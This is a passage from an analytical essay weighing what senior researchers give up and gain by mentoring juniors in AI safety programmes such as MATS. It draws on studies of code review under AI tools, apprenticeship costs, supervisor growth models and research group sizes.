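They don't isolate the effect of supervision, though. People who sit together also chat, interrupt one another and go to more meetings in person. Juniors had the same distractions and did not write less, which suggests supervision was the main cause of the seniors' loss. But the help juniors received may have made up for the time they lost to distractions, so distractions could still explain part of the seniors' loss.

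The number of programs is also hard to translate into a quantity of research. Engineers at the retailer were encouraged to write small, separate programs, so a count of them is a reasonable measure of how much the engineers did, but a senior researcher's output in a year may depend mainly on one good idea. If mentors give up their least important tasks first, losing a tenth of their time reduces the value of their work by less than a tenth. The loss could be larger if meetings break up the long periods of concentration that a hard problem needs. We can't tell from a count of programs which of these is true of research.

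Supervision also differs between the retailer and MATS. A reviewer at the retailer usually knows the product and comments on code the firm needs anyway, whereas a mentor may have to learn the details of a project separate from their own, which makes each hour of review less efficient. On the other hand, a fellow typically meets a mentor once a week, while engineers on the same team meet every day. The study gives good reason to expect that supervision reduces a senior researcher's own output, but these differences make the 11.7% figure unsuitable for a calculation about MATS.

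### When AI tools give seniors more to check

AI tools let a junior researcher write more code, run more experiments and draft more text in a week, but somebody still has to judge whether the results are right. If the junior can't, the extra output adds to the senior's work.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues looked for this effect in open-source software, where anyone can propose a change and a small group of experienced contributors decides whether to accept it. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Its preview version, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages. They compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with those in other languages, from a year before the release to a year after it.

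Projects in the supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests (proposed changes), and each pull request needed 2.4% more follow-up changes to correct it. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits (saved changes). The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits.

The paper also mistakenly gives a much larger figure, 42.9%, for the fall in core contributors' commits. Xu and colleagues analysed the logarithm of commits, and their coefficient for core contributors relative to other contributors was −0.357. They converted this to a percentage by calculating e^0.357 − 1, which is the formula for a rise. A coefficient of −0.357 multiplies commits by e^−0.357, or 0.70, so the fall relative to other contributors is about 30%. Other contributors' own coefficient was +0.142. Adding the two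 gives −0.215 for core contributors, a fall of about 19%, so the figure in the paper's abstract is correct.

It is less clear that reviewing caused the fall. Xu and colleagues estimate that an average core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. If reviewing explained the whole decline, each extra review would have had to take as long as about sixteen commits. They also mention nine fewer pull requests a year, but the coefficients in their main analysis add up to a rise in pull requests of about 7%. Core contributors may have put similar amounts of work into fewer commits. Xu and colleagues also could not see who was using Copilot. Results from an early code-completion tool are a poor guide to the effects of the agents of 2026, which can write a whole change.

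*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied more recent tools at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. They had roughly done so by April 2026, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Because the company had also grown, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

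Each reviewer did about as much careful reviewing as before, although the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Since there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, about 1.7 times as many received a comment as before, or 1.1 times as many per reviewer. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Software took over much of the checking, and by the end automated reviewers looked at 84% of pull requests.

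So reviewers' time did not cover all the checking needed, and some work went without close examination. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, since the company reversed no larger a share of changes than before. They warn that this measure misses slower problems, such as code that is difficult to maintain. Examining work less closely would be riskier in safety research. Faulty software often breaks, so somebody notices and reverses the change, but a faulty experiment may produce a believable number that then goes into a paper.

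*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 in July and August 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, about the upper estimate of the time a MATS mentor spends talking with all their fellows. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Respondents were also more likely to say that they now reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and that code authors could not explain their own changes. These are impressions from about 9% of the people contacted, but they fit what He and colleagues found in another company's records.

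The interviews also suggest why each review can take more effort. Reviewers used to save time by trusting colleagues whose code had usually worked. One developer said that every change now needed "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code", because a reviewer can't tell how much thought the author gave it. Mentors rely on the same kind of trust when they check a fellow's work less closely after several sound results. That becomes risky if an AI agent did most of the work and the fellow didn't examine it.

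So far there is no sign that using AI to review work has removed the backlog. Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed said it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This doesn't show that AI review makes matters worse, because overloaded reviewers may have been the first to try it. Developers found it more helpful to have authors check their work before asking for a review. A mentor could likewise ask a fellow to bring one result she can explain and defend instead of five she has barely looked at.

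### AI agents as a rival for senior time

AI also changes what a senior researcher gives up by mentoring. In an hour they might once have spent writing code or running one experiment, they can now set tasks for several AI agents and check the results. If this makes the senior's own work more productive, each hour spent with a fellow means giving up more of that work, even if the fellow needs no more help than before.

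At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised monthly pull requests by 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 86% for managers. The difference between ordinary and senior engineers could be due to chance. He and colleagues think managers gained more because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Mentors, like managers, spend much of their time on other people's work and may have only short periods for their own.

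The effect on a placement depends on whether the junior's output rises as well. In the 36-week example, the junior produced 4.8 hours' worth of work a week and took 3.56 hours of senior time, for a net gain of about 1.2 hours. If AI makes each senior hour worth 42% more, the same supervision uses the equivalent of 5.05 of the old hours, slightly more than the junior produces. She would have to become only about 5% more productive to break even. If her usable output rises by 27%, the net gain is about 1.0 hours, close to the original 1.2. But the 27% and 42% figures are increases in pull requests, not in hours saved or research done, and a junior who produces more may also need more checking.

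An agent has some practical advantages over a fellow for the mentor, who doesn't have to read forty applications to find one, can start it at any hour and can drop a failing task without harming anybody's career. But its work needs the same judgement from the mentor as a fellow's, so a mentor who uses both must divide the same limited attention between them. A count of pull requests excludes mentoring, so we can't tell from the company's records whether its managers made time to write code by spending less time with their staff.

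The survey by Newman and colleagues provides more direct evidence that AI is changing the time seniors spend on juniors' work. Of the developers who answered, 62% agreed that exchanges with authors during review now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee, who used to see review as a way of training engineers, said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". A senior in that position still spends time on review, but if the junior passes the comments to an agent without learning from them, the senior could direct the agent faster alone.

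## What supervision returns, now and later

In return for three hours of supervision a week, a fellow may do work the mentor would otherwise have done herself, such as an experiment for her current paper. The fellow may also finish a project that nobody else would have got to, and may learn enough to need less supervision later or to supervise others.

The break-even formula counts a junior's output as the hours a senior would have needed to produce it. This is right for work the mentor would have done anyway, because the junior's work frees those hours. It usually overvalues a project that nobody would otherwise have done, since the mentor presumably thought her own work was a better use of her time. In the twelve-week example, the junior produced 57.6 senior hours' worth of work for 56 hours of senior time. If an hour of work on the junior's project is worth only half an hour on the mentor's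 own, that output is worth 28.8 hours, and the placement loses about 27 hours, not counting the benefit of training.

### What mentors said they gained

MATS asked mentors in its winter 2023–24 round what they hoped to gain from mentoring, and asked them afterwards what they had gained. The most common benefits were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Mentors mostly got what they had hoped for. The largest exception was their own research agenda, which advanced for far fewer mentors than had expected it to.

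MATS attributes this mainly to first-time mentors, who expected more than was possible in ten weeks. That is plausible, since 16 of the 23 mentors were new to the programme. Fellows who stayed for the extension also recalled that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Comparing new and returning mentors would test the explanation, but MATS reports only a combined result.

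MATS also asked mentors to name the biggest thing that had happened only because they took part. One named a project on benchmarks for interpretability that "is getting done, and it otherwise wouldn't have". Another credited an earlier round with a whole line of work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. If that is right, a single project may have been worth more than many ordinary placements, and a mentor's ranking of projects is a poor guide to which are best.

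Other answers were more modest. One mentor supposed that without their help two fewer people would have had the chance to try research, though perhaps not the two fellows in question, at least one of whom seemed to have had another offer. Another thought the research mattered less than the practice in mentoring. This mentor planned to take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two, and estimated that MATS had sped up the growth of their mentoring by three to six months. On average, mentors judged that the round had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. The break-even formula leaves out this part of the return.

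### What fellows published

The extension, which 36 of that winter's fellows began in April 2024, gives a better idea of what fellows produce when they have time to finish. About 75% published their results in some form, such as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. MATS reports the share with peer-reviewed papers inconsistently, as both 57% of all 36 fellows (about 20 people) and 57% of those who published anything (about 15).

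Either number is respectable for half a year's work by newcomers. Equal shares of the fellows said their output had fallen short of their goals, met them or exceeded them. Because the one-off hours had already been spent, these papers probably took less senior time than the same work by new fellows would have.

It is much harder to say how many of the papers exist because of the supervision. MATS chose the 36 from 50 applicants, partly on their mentors' endorsements, so they were the fellows most likely to publish anyway. Before the winter round began, 24% of fellows said that without MATS they might be doing alignment research alone, and 13% said they might be doing it with another mentor. Some of them would have written similar papers without MATS. The applicants MATS narrowly rejected would be the obvious comparison group, but nobody tracked them.

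Another problem with surveys of former fellows is that those who reply may not be typical. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS heard from 123 alumni. Only four named the 2024 extension as their latest round, and all four had published something and worked at an AI safety organisation. When MATS had followed up 18 people from that extension about five months after it ended, three had no job. The later respondents had had another seven to nine months to publish and find work, but MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound on its effect.

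### Do students raise their supervisors' output?

Universities offer better evidence on cause and effect, because outside events sometimes change the supply of students. *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (Borjas, Doran and Shen, 2017) studies one of the largest such changes. China sent almost no doctoral students abroad during the Cultural Revolution, but after Deng Xiaoping's reforms of December 1978, the number of Chinese students earning mathematics doctorates at American universities rose from 65 in 1980 to 381 in 1990. These students were much more likely than other students to choose an advisor of Chinese heritage, so the reforms changed the supply of students for some professors far more than for others.

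Borjas and colleagues identified Chinese-American advisors by surname and followed 219 of them, along with 5,277 other advisors, from 1975 to 2004. All had published before 1986, so the reforms did not start any of their careers. The baseline was advisors in departments with little or no history of Chinese-American supervision, which few of the new students joined. The researchers then compared how each group's output changed after 1989, when papers from the new students' doctoral work should have begun to appear in large numbers.

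Relative to the baseline, Chinese-American advisors published 0.167 more papers a year, a rise of roughly 11% from their earlier average of about 1.5. The standard error is 0.089, which puts the 95% confidence interval between just below zero and about a third of a paper, so the evidence for a gain is only suggestive. Citations per paper did not change. Part of the gain came from papers written with Chinese students and other Chinese mathematicians, but Borjas and colleagues also found some increase in papers written without them, which they take as a sign that students gave their advisors new ideas.

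The number of students hardly changed, so this result doesn't measure what an extra student adds to a supervisor's research. Each year the average Chinese-American advisor graduated 0.077 more Chinese doctoral students and 0.050 fewer others, and the small net increase could be due to chance. The new students weren't clearly more capable, since those who stayed in research went on to publish about as much as their American contemporaries. Advisors probably did better because they found the new students easier to work with. That supports letting mentors in a fellowship choose their own fellows, but it doesn't show whether a mentor should take one more.

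Meanwhile, other professors in the departments that drew most of the Chinese students supervised fewer American students and published over half a paper less per decade than the baseline group. Across about 800 professors, that was a loss of at least 40 papers a year, against a gain of about 37 for the 219 Chinese-American advisors. Borjas and colleagues also conclude that the gain and loss were probably similar in size. NBER's *Ethnic Complementarities in Academic Collaborations* (2015), a summary of an earlier draft, attributes the loss to the roughly fixed number of doctoral places and infers that larger programmes would have avoided it while keeping the gain. That follows only if the professors could have supervised the extra students as effectively as their existing ones.

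*Skilled Immigration and Innovation*, by Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus, is a better source on the effect of additional students. It covers 2,300 science and engineering departments at American universities between 1973 and 1998, and uses enrolment changes with outside causes to isolate the students' contribution. Departments that gained students this way published more, and foreign and American students added about the same amount. But the study counts professors' and students' publications together, so a department's total would rise even if every professor published slightly less, provided the students more than made up for it.

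Given the two studies, doctoral students probably add to research on balance, but it is unclear whether their supervisors personally gain. A mathematics doctorate took a median of six years, compared with twelve weeks for a MATS fellowship, so professors had far longer to get back what they put in. Mathematicians also depend on students less than some scientists do. Borjas and colleagues contrast mathematics with chemistry, where students in the advisor's laboratory do most of the research. Experimental AI safety work is probably in between, since a fellow can run experiments for a mentor, but much of the difficulty is in choosing which ones to run.

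### Training as an investment

An early loss can be worth accepting if the junior improves. The ten-week placement in the break-even example lost two senior hours. If the training cut the supervision she needs from three hours a week to two, with no change in her output, each further week would gain 2.8 senior hours and make up the loss within a week.

MATS has some evidence of how much more independent its fellows become. It asks them to rate their research taste on a scale where 5 means they notice when a project is stuck but may not see a good way out, and 8 means they usually find and pursue fruitful directions alone. Over the winter 2023–24 round, the average self-rating rose by 1.35 points, a little under half the gap between those levels. Halfway through, mentors rated their fellows' taste 7.2 on average. Both figures suggest that a typical fellow ends the programme needing less help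 but still some. These ratings are subjective, however, and a person's idea of an 8 may change during ten weeks among researchers.

Employers who train apprentices face the same decision, and researchers in Switzerland and Germany regularly survey them about the cost. Apprentices there work at a firm for several years and spend part of the week at a vocational school. To calculate the net cost, the researchers add up what the firm spends on each apprentice, including pay and trainers' time, and subtract the value of the apprentice's work.

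On average, Swiss firms gain money while training apprentices, and German firms lose it. Gehret, Kuhn and Schweri (2025), in *Coûts, bénéfices et qualité de la formation*, surveyed 6,686 Swiss training firms about the year 2022/23. The average apprentice brought the firm a net benefit of 4,500 francs a year, and 71% of contracts were profitable during the training. For the same year, BIBB, Germany's federal institute for vocational training, surveyed about 3,200 training firms and found an average net cost of 8,086 euros per apprentice. About 26% of German apprentices brought in more than they cost.

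Wages probably explain much of the difference. An apprentice's work is worth what the firm would have paid someone else to do it, so training is profitable where apprentices earn little compared with skilled staff. Economists matched Austrian firms with similar Swiss firms in the same occupations and found that the Austrian firms invested 4,200 euros a year per apprentice, while the Swiss firms gained 3,400. They attributed the gap to the two countries' wage structures. The same reasoning should apply to Germany, which the comparison did not include.

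A firm's return also depends on how much time apprentices spend on productive work. Some Swiss apprentices also study for a vocational baccalaureate, which takes them away from the firm more often. According to HEFP's *Coûts, bénéfices et qualité de la formation* (2025), this lowers the firm's net benefit by about 3,000 francs, though not below zero. The return also varies by trade. Apprenticeships in information technology, probably the closest of these trades to AI safety research, only break even in Switzerland, according to the economics magazine Die Volkswirtschaft, and made a loss in some earlier surveys.

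German firms keep training at a loss because they expect to get the money back. *Apprenticeship training or external recruitment of skilled workers*, by Wenzelmann, Schönfeld and colleagues, reports that the value of apprentices' work rises steeply during training and that firms are keen to keep those they have trained. BIBB found that the cost of the alternative, recruiting skilled workers from outside, had risen much faster than the net cost of training. But only 37% of apprentices are still with the firm after five years, according to a 2024 talk for Leando, a German portal for workplace trainers. A three-year apprenticeship at the average net cost comes to about 24,000 euros, so if only those 37% repaid the cost of training everyone, each would have to be worth about 66,000 euros more to the firm than they cost. The real figure is lower, because people who leave after two or three years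 have also repaid something.

These figures are sums of money, whereas the break-even formula counts only senior time and leaves out stipends. BIBB puts the cost of employing a German apprentice at 15,808 euros a year, or 60% of what the firm spends on the training. Leaving that out turns the average net cost of 8,086 euros into a surplus of about 7,700 euros. German apprentices' work therefore more than covers their trainers' time, materials and other costs, and the firm makes a loss only because it also pays them. In both countries, the average apprentice repays the supervision during the training. Fellows may not, because an apprentice electrician can soon do routine jobs that customers pay for, and research has fewer of those.

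A mentor is also in a weaker position than a German employer, because fellows mostly go on to work for somebody else. The mentor bears the early loss, and another organisation benefits from the trained researcher. There are exceptions, such as Vanessa Kosoy, who mentors in the learning-theoretic agenda and gained a hire for it from an earlier round. But mentors who count only their own gains will take fewer fellows than would be best for the field. For the field, "staying" means staying in AI safety. Of the 18 people MATS followed up after the 2024 extension, 11 were working on AI safety full time and 4 did some related work, but five months of follow-up is too short to compare with the German five years.

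Training also accounts for only part of a trained person's later success. *Dissertation Paths*, a study of economics doctorates at eight selective American schools, finds that students of prolific, research-active advisors go on to publish more. When the study compares whole schools instead of individual students, the evidence that advisors cause this is much weaker, which suggests that successful advisors largely attract students who would have done well anyway. The same probably applies to mentors who pick one applicant in twenty.

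Former fellows' explanations partly support this. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a reference may only change which good applicant gets a job. Even then, the reference helps an employer who would otherwise have hired the weaker applicant.

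### How supervisors multiply

Some juniors eventually supervise juniors of their own, and then the returns compound. Suppose each supervisor takes on r juniors a year, a share p of them become supervisors L years later, and a share a of existing supervisors leave each year. If the number of supervisors grows steadily at rate g, there were fewer of them L years ago by a factor of exp(−gL). Today's new supervisors are the successful juniors of that smaller group, so for each current supervisor there are r × p × exp(−gL) new ones a year. Subtracting those who leave gives

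g = r × p × exp(−gL) − a.

Since g is on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically. With illustrative inputs of two juniors a year (r = 2), three years to become a supervisor (L = 3) and 5% of supervisors leaving each year (a = 0.05), the number of supervisors grows about 10% a year if one junior in ten becomes a supervisor and about 18% if one in five does. After ten years, 100 supervisors would become about 270 at the lower rate and 620 at the higher. The table gives the growth rate when juniors take longer to become supervisors or more supervisors leave.

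| Assumptions | One in ten becomes a supervisor (p = 0.1) | One in five (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 5% leave | 9.9% | 18.2% |
| Six years, 5% leave | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| Three years, 10% leave | 6.5% | 15.3% |

r and p affect growth only through their product. If a mentor takes twice as many juniors but gives each so little attention that they are half as likely to become supervisors, growth doesn't change. The number of supervisors holds steady when r × p equals a, which in the first row means that one junior in forty becomes a supervisor. This low requirement explains why people who run training programmes find the argument from multiplication so attractive.

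Late in 2025 someone who helps to run MATS argued online that AI safety should give founders and field-builders more status, because growing the field ten- to a hundredfold in eight years would take people who multiply the work of others. In the model, with two juniors per supervisor, three years of training and 5% leaving, 40% of all juniors would have to become supervisors for the field to grow tenfold in that time, or about 29% a year. Hundredfold growth would be impossible on those assumptions, even if every junior became a supervisor. It would take far more juniors per supervisor, much faster training or many seniors arriving from other fields.

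No one has measured p for AI safety. Winter 2023–24 mentors judged that 16% of the fellows they assessed could found a new safety research organisation within a year if they wanted to, and one person from the following extension did co-found one. But the mentors were rating ability, and most supervisors never found an organisation. A mentor deciding whether to take a fellow also needs to know how much the placement would raise that person's chance of becoming a supervisor, which is different from p, the number in the model. The increase is zero for someone who would have become a supervisor anyway, however many juniors she goes on to train.

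### Whether newcomers work on the right problems

The model treats every new supervisor as equally useful. In the discussion under that post, a critic objected that multiplier effects are hard to get and easy to overestimate, because it is very difficult to keep other people from drifting off the right problem to one that is easier "but ultimately useless". The critic thought MATS had drifted in this way by dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and taking on many who worked on easy ones.

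The post's author replied that the complaint concerned two particular mentors. Both did important research, but one had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. The decision was based partly on input from a selection committee that included experts in the mentors' field, and partly on feedback from past fellows. MATS had also offered to help both mentors hire. The critic accepted that these were the two cases, conceded that the original comment was low-effort and gave no argument, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across. The critic still held the general point, and said the underlying disagreement was with most of the alignment field about which problems matter.

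So the reply answers the charge against MATS but not the objection about multiplication. In the growth equation, if half of all new supervisors drift to useless problems and train their own juniors to work on them, the useful group grows as if p were half as large. If one junior in five becomes a supervisor, this cuts the useful group's growth from 18% a year to 10%. If only one in ten does, and three-quarters of new supervisors drift, the useful group stops growing. The total number of supervisors would still rise by 10% a year, so a programme that counted only its alumni's jobs would miss the problem.

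Others in the discussion offered anecdotal evidence on drift. One, who had helped recruit at AI safety workshops between 2018 and 2020, recalled that the clearest effect of the conversations there was that one participant left a job outside machine learning to make AI more capable at OpenAI, but still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. Another claimed that by the end of a recent MATS round half the fellows could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival. A fellow from that summer's round, who had also attended one two years earlier, called this "somewhat true" but thought that most of the others were very concerned. The post's author answered that fellows' technical ability had risen steadily by measures such as mentors' ratings and coding scores, but those measures would not show whether fellows were choosing the right problems.

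## How many juniors one senior can supervise

In the growth model, taking twice as many juniors helps the field only if each junior's chance of becoming a supervisor falls by less than half. That depends on how many juniors a mentor can give enough attention to, and AI safety programmes have chosen very different numbers.

### Ratios at AI safety programmes

At MATS, the number of fellows per mentor has fallen by almost three-quarters in four years. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the first full-scale round, and *Summer 2025* lists 98 and 57. For summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. LASR Labs, a full-time programme in London, has a fixed ratio. Participants spend a week assessing possible projects, then each team of three or four has twelve weeks to write one paper under a supervisor.

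| Programme and dates | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 120 | about 100 | 1.2 |
| Neel Nanda's MATS stream, January–March 2026 | about 8 | 1 | 8 |
| LASR Labs, January–April 2027 | 3–4 per team | 1 per team | 3–4 |

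Winter 2023–24 has two ratios because MATS gives 20 mentors in the summary of its report but names 23 later on.

Other programmes publish their size but not their ratio of juniors to supervisors. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is part-time and remote, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round. Anthropic planned a pilot fellowship for 10 to 15 people and now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each works for four months on a project that a mentor has usually pitched. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, presents 36 fellows but does not give the number of supervisors.

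### Why a headcount misleads

Most mentors have research jobs elsewhere and give MATS only part of their week. In a headcount, a mentor who sees one fellow for half an hour counts the same as a mentor who spends a day a week on eight. A fellow in summer 2026 therefore did not necessarily get almost four times as much attention as one in summer 2022.

The ratio of fellows to mentors also counts every mentor when several share a fellow. In 2026 the largest MATS stream, the "megastream", brought together researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations. Each project there has a primary mentor, and some have co-mentors who attend meetings as needed. If a fellow has one primary mentor and two co-mentors who come once a month, the ratio is a third of a fellow per mentor, but the fellow gets little more supervision than they would from the primary mentor alone.

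Streams also differ in size, so the average fellow is in a larger group than the average mentor supervises. Suppose four mentors take one fellow each and a fifth takes eight. The average mentor has 2.4 fellows, but eight of the twelve fellows are in the largest group, so the average fellow is in a group of 5.7. The gap between the two averages always equals the variance of the group sizes divided by their mean. MATS's streams have been about this uneven. In winter 2023–24, MATS gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable, up to a limit the mentor chose. It explained that an experienced mentor might get four places before a less experienced one got any, but that a new mentor's first fellow might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

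The ratio for a single round also leaves out fellows from earlier rounds who stayed on for an extension. With three rounds a year, a mentor who took one fellow per round and kept each for nine months would have two or three at a time, even though each round's ratio would be one.

Mentors also differ in seniority. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, so someone can be a fellow in one programme and a mentor in another within a year. Recruiting such mentors increases the supply of supervision, but some may still need guidance themselves, and an hour with them is not equivalent to an hour with someone who has led a research team.

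A programme may have fewer fellows per mentor than its mentors could supervise. In winter 2023–24, for example, funding rather than a shortage of mentors limited the number of fellows.

### Senior hours per junior

Hours of supervision are a better measure, where programmes publish them. In winter 2023–24, when there were about three fellows to each mentor, fellows reported a mean of three hours a week of their mentor's time. They rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, so three fellows per mentor was not obviously too many. One fellow valued the freedom but thought their mentor was "probably not involved enough", because the mentor knew the project only at a high level.

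Nanda's stream has a much higher ratio of juniors to seniors and fewer hours. Nanda meets each of four pairs for an hour and a half a week, which comes to six hours, or 45 minutes per fellow. That excludes time spent on written messages and reading drafts. In one earlier round, Nanda also helped another eight to ten participants who had not got past the online phase write papers on their projects, so the true number of juniors was about twice the eight in the table.

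SPAR's mentors choose to give between two and ten hours a week. Split among three mentees, that would be between 40 minutes and three hours and 20 minutes each. This may be as much time per mentee as MATS provides, for mentees who work only 5 to 20 hours a week. In the break-even example, each hour of a junior's work was worth 0.12 senior hours, so ten hours a week would be worth 1.2 senior hours. A mentor who gave that junior more than about 70 minutes a week would lose time on the immediate work, even without counting selection. Part-time placements therefore need lighter supervision than full-time ones to break even, unless their main purpose is to find out who is good at research.

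### Ways of sharing a mentor

How many fellows a mentor can supervise in a given number of hours depends on who attends the meetings. The table shows how much time a mentor with eight fellows would spend in scheduled meetings under several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mentor's hours a week | Mentor's time per fellow | Meeting time each fellow gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour with each fellow | 8 | 60 minutes | 1 hour |
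| One hour with each, plus a two-hour group meeting | 10 | 75 minutes | 3 hours |
| An hour and a half with each pair | 6 | 45 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| One hour with each team of four | 2 | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| One hour with all eight together | 1 | 7.5 minutes | 1 hour |

One-to-one meetings take the most time per fellow, and the mentor gives the same advice several times. But each fellow has to explain their own reasoning, so the mentor learns whose judgement to trust. The mentor must know this before endorsing anyone for an extension. Fellows can also admit to being lost more easily when only the mentor is present.

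Nanda meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half. Compared with meeting each fellow alone for an hour, this gives fellows 50% more meeting time and takes 25% less of the mentor's time. But a pair writes one paper, so eight fellows produce four projects instead of eight, and each project takes an hour and a half of the mentor's time instead of an hour. A pair's paper therefore has to be worth one and a half solo projects to return as much per mentor hour. This is plausible, since two people can check each other's work and keep going when one is stuck. Nanda reports that all recent fellows have published their paper at a leading machine-learning conference, though there is no comparison with fellows working alone. Larger teams let a mentor supervise more fellows in the same time, but a team of four at LASR Labs has six pairs of people who have to agree, and all four lose their project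 if the idea fails.

Some mentors combine group and individual meetings. A stream run by researchers at New York University in winter 2023–24 offered each project team an hour a week, along with occasional individual meetings and an "all hands" meeting. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now leads another team at Google DeepMind, holds one weekly group meeting and arranges individual conversations when something comes up. This puts one-to-one time where it is most useful, but the mentor has to notice who is in trouble.

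Mentors who share a stream can share the work of selection. Applicants to the megastream fill in one application for all its mentors, who use the same technical infrastructure and can cover for one another. Conmy similarly saves time by interviewing people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda cannot take. But an hour with two mentors present uses two senior hours. Responsibility can also become unclear, which is presumably why every megastream project has a single primary mentor.

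Fellows can answer many of one another's questions. Some megastream teams meet daily without a mentor, and a typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center spends about a quarter of the week collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Such help takes little mentor time, but it takes time from whoever gives it. Another fellow can find a bug or explain a method, but is less likely to notice that the whole project is a bad idea, since both are still learning to judge that. Nanda's online phase has about 32 participants and one mentor, so it depends heavily on peers. The median participant rates it as worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done with the time, but Nanda warns that its lack of structure works badly for some people.

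### Group size and output in universities

Nobody has compared AI safety fellows in groups of different sizes, but there are several studies of university research groups. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked biologists who led groups in British universities how many people worked for them. Of the 2,849 they contacted, 398 replied and had been at the same university for five years. The average group had 7.3 members, including its leader, and had published 22 papers in that time. A group twice the size of another published about 48% more papers.

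Cook and colleagues found a simpler explanation for this than an overstretched leader. A straight line fitted the data about as well as a curve. On this line, a group published 10.1 papers, plus 1.9 for each member other than the leader. A leader with three others would publish about 16 papers, or 4.0 per head, and a leader with six others about 21.5, or 3.1 per head. The average falls because the leader's large contribution is divided among more people, even though each new member adds as much as the last. Most groups had fewer than ten people, so the line is a poor guide to very large ones.

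The 1.9 papers are net of whatever the leader gave up to supervise, so they are closer to the quantity in the break-even formula than a count of juniors' own papers would be. But they probably overstate what a new member adds. Good researchers win the grants that pay for staff, and promising students want to work for them, so larger groups would publish more even if size itself made no difference. Group size also explained less than 20% of the variation in output. Seniority mattered more clearly, with each postdoctoral researcher associated with 3.5 extra papers over five years and each doctoral student with only 1.5.

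Cook and colleagues recommend funding more leaders with small groups, unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. That advice assumes that more people are ready to lead. If too few are, the choice is whether to add juniors to existing groups. If output rises linearly with group size, each added junior still raises total output.

Other research is inconclusive. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a review of 51 papers, found more evidence of increasing returns to size, where output grows faster than the unit does, than of diminishing returns, but most of that evidence concerns whole universities and institutes. Of the twelve papers with a single conclusion about research teams, three found increasing returns, three found constant returns, three found diminishing returns, two found that productivity peaked at a medium size,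 and one was unclear.

### What happens to people from large groups

A count of papers doesn't show what the juniors go on to do. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, studied this by linking the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, to publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a mentee's group as everyone the same mentor trained who graduated within five years before or after that mentee, so the members of a group may never all have worked together. Among people who graduated in the same year, they compared the quarter from the largest groups with the quarter from the smallest. They counted a mentee as having "survived" in academia if the mentee trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduating.

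People from large groups stayed in academia much less often than people from small ones. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* puts the survival rates for physics in 1990 at 33% for large groups and 61% for small ones. The final version of the study, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It used data on more than 1.5 million researchers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025).

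Among those who did not drop out, people from large groups had more citations and more mentees of their own. In the 2022 version, this advantage disappeared when the averages included people who had dropped out, except that chemists from large groups still trained more people.

For a field that needs more supervisors, the number of survivors per mentor matters more than each mentee's chances. At the 1990 physics rates, a mentor with a large group would need 1.85 times as many mentees as one with a small group to produce the same number of survivors, so a mentor with twice as many would produce slightly more. The best group size for the field may therefore be larger than the best size for the mentees, even if crowding causes the dropouts.

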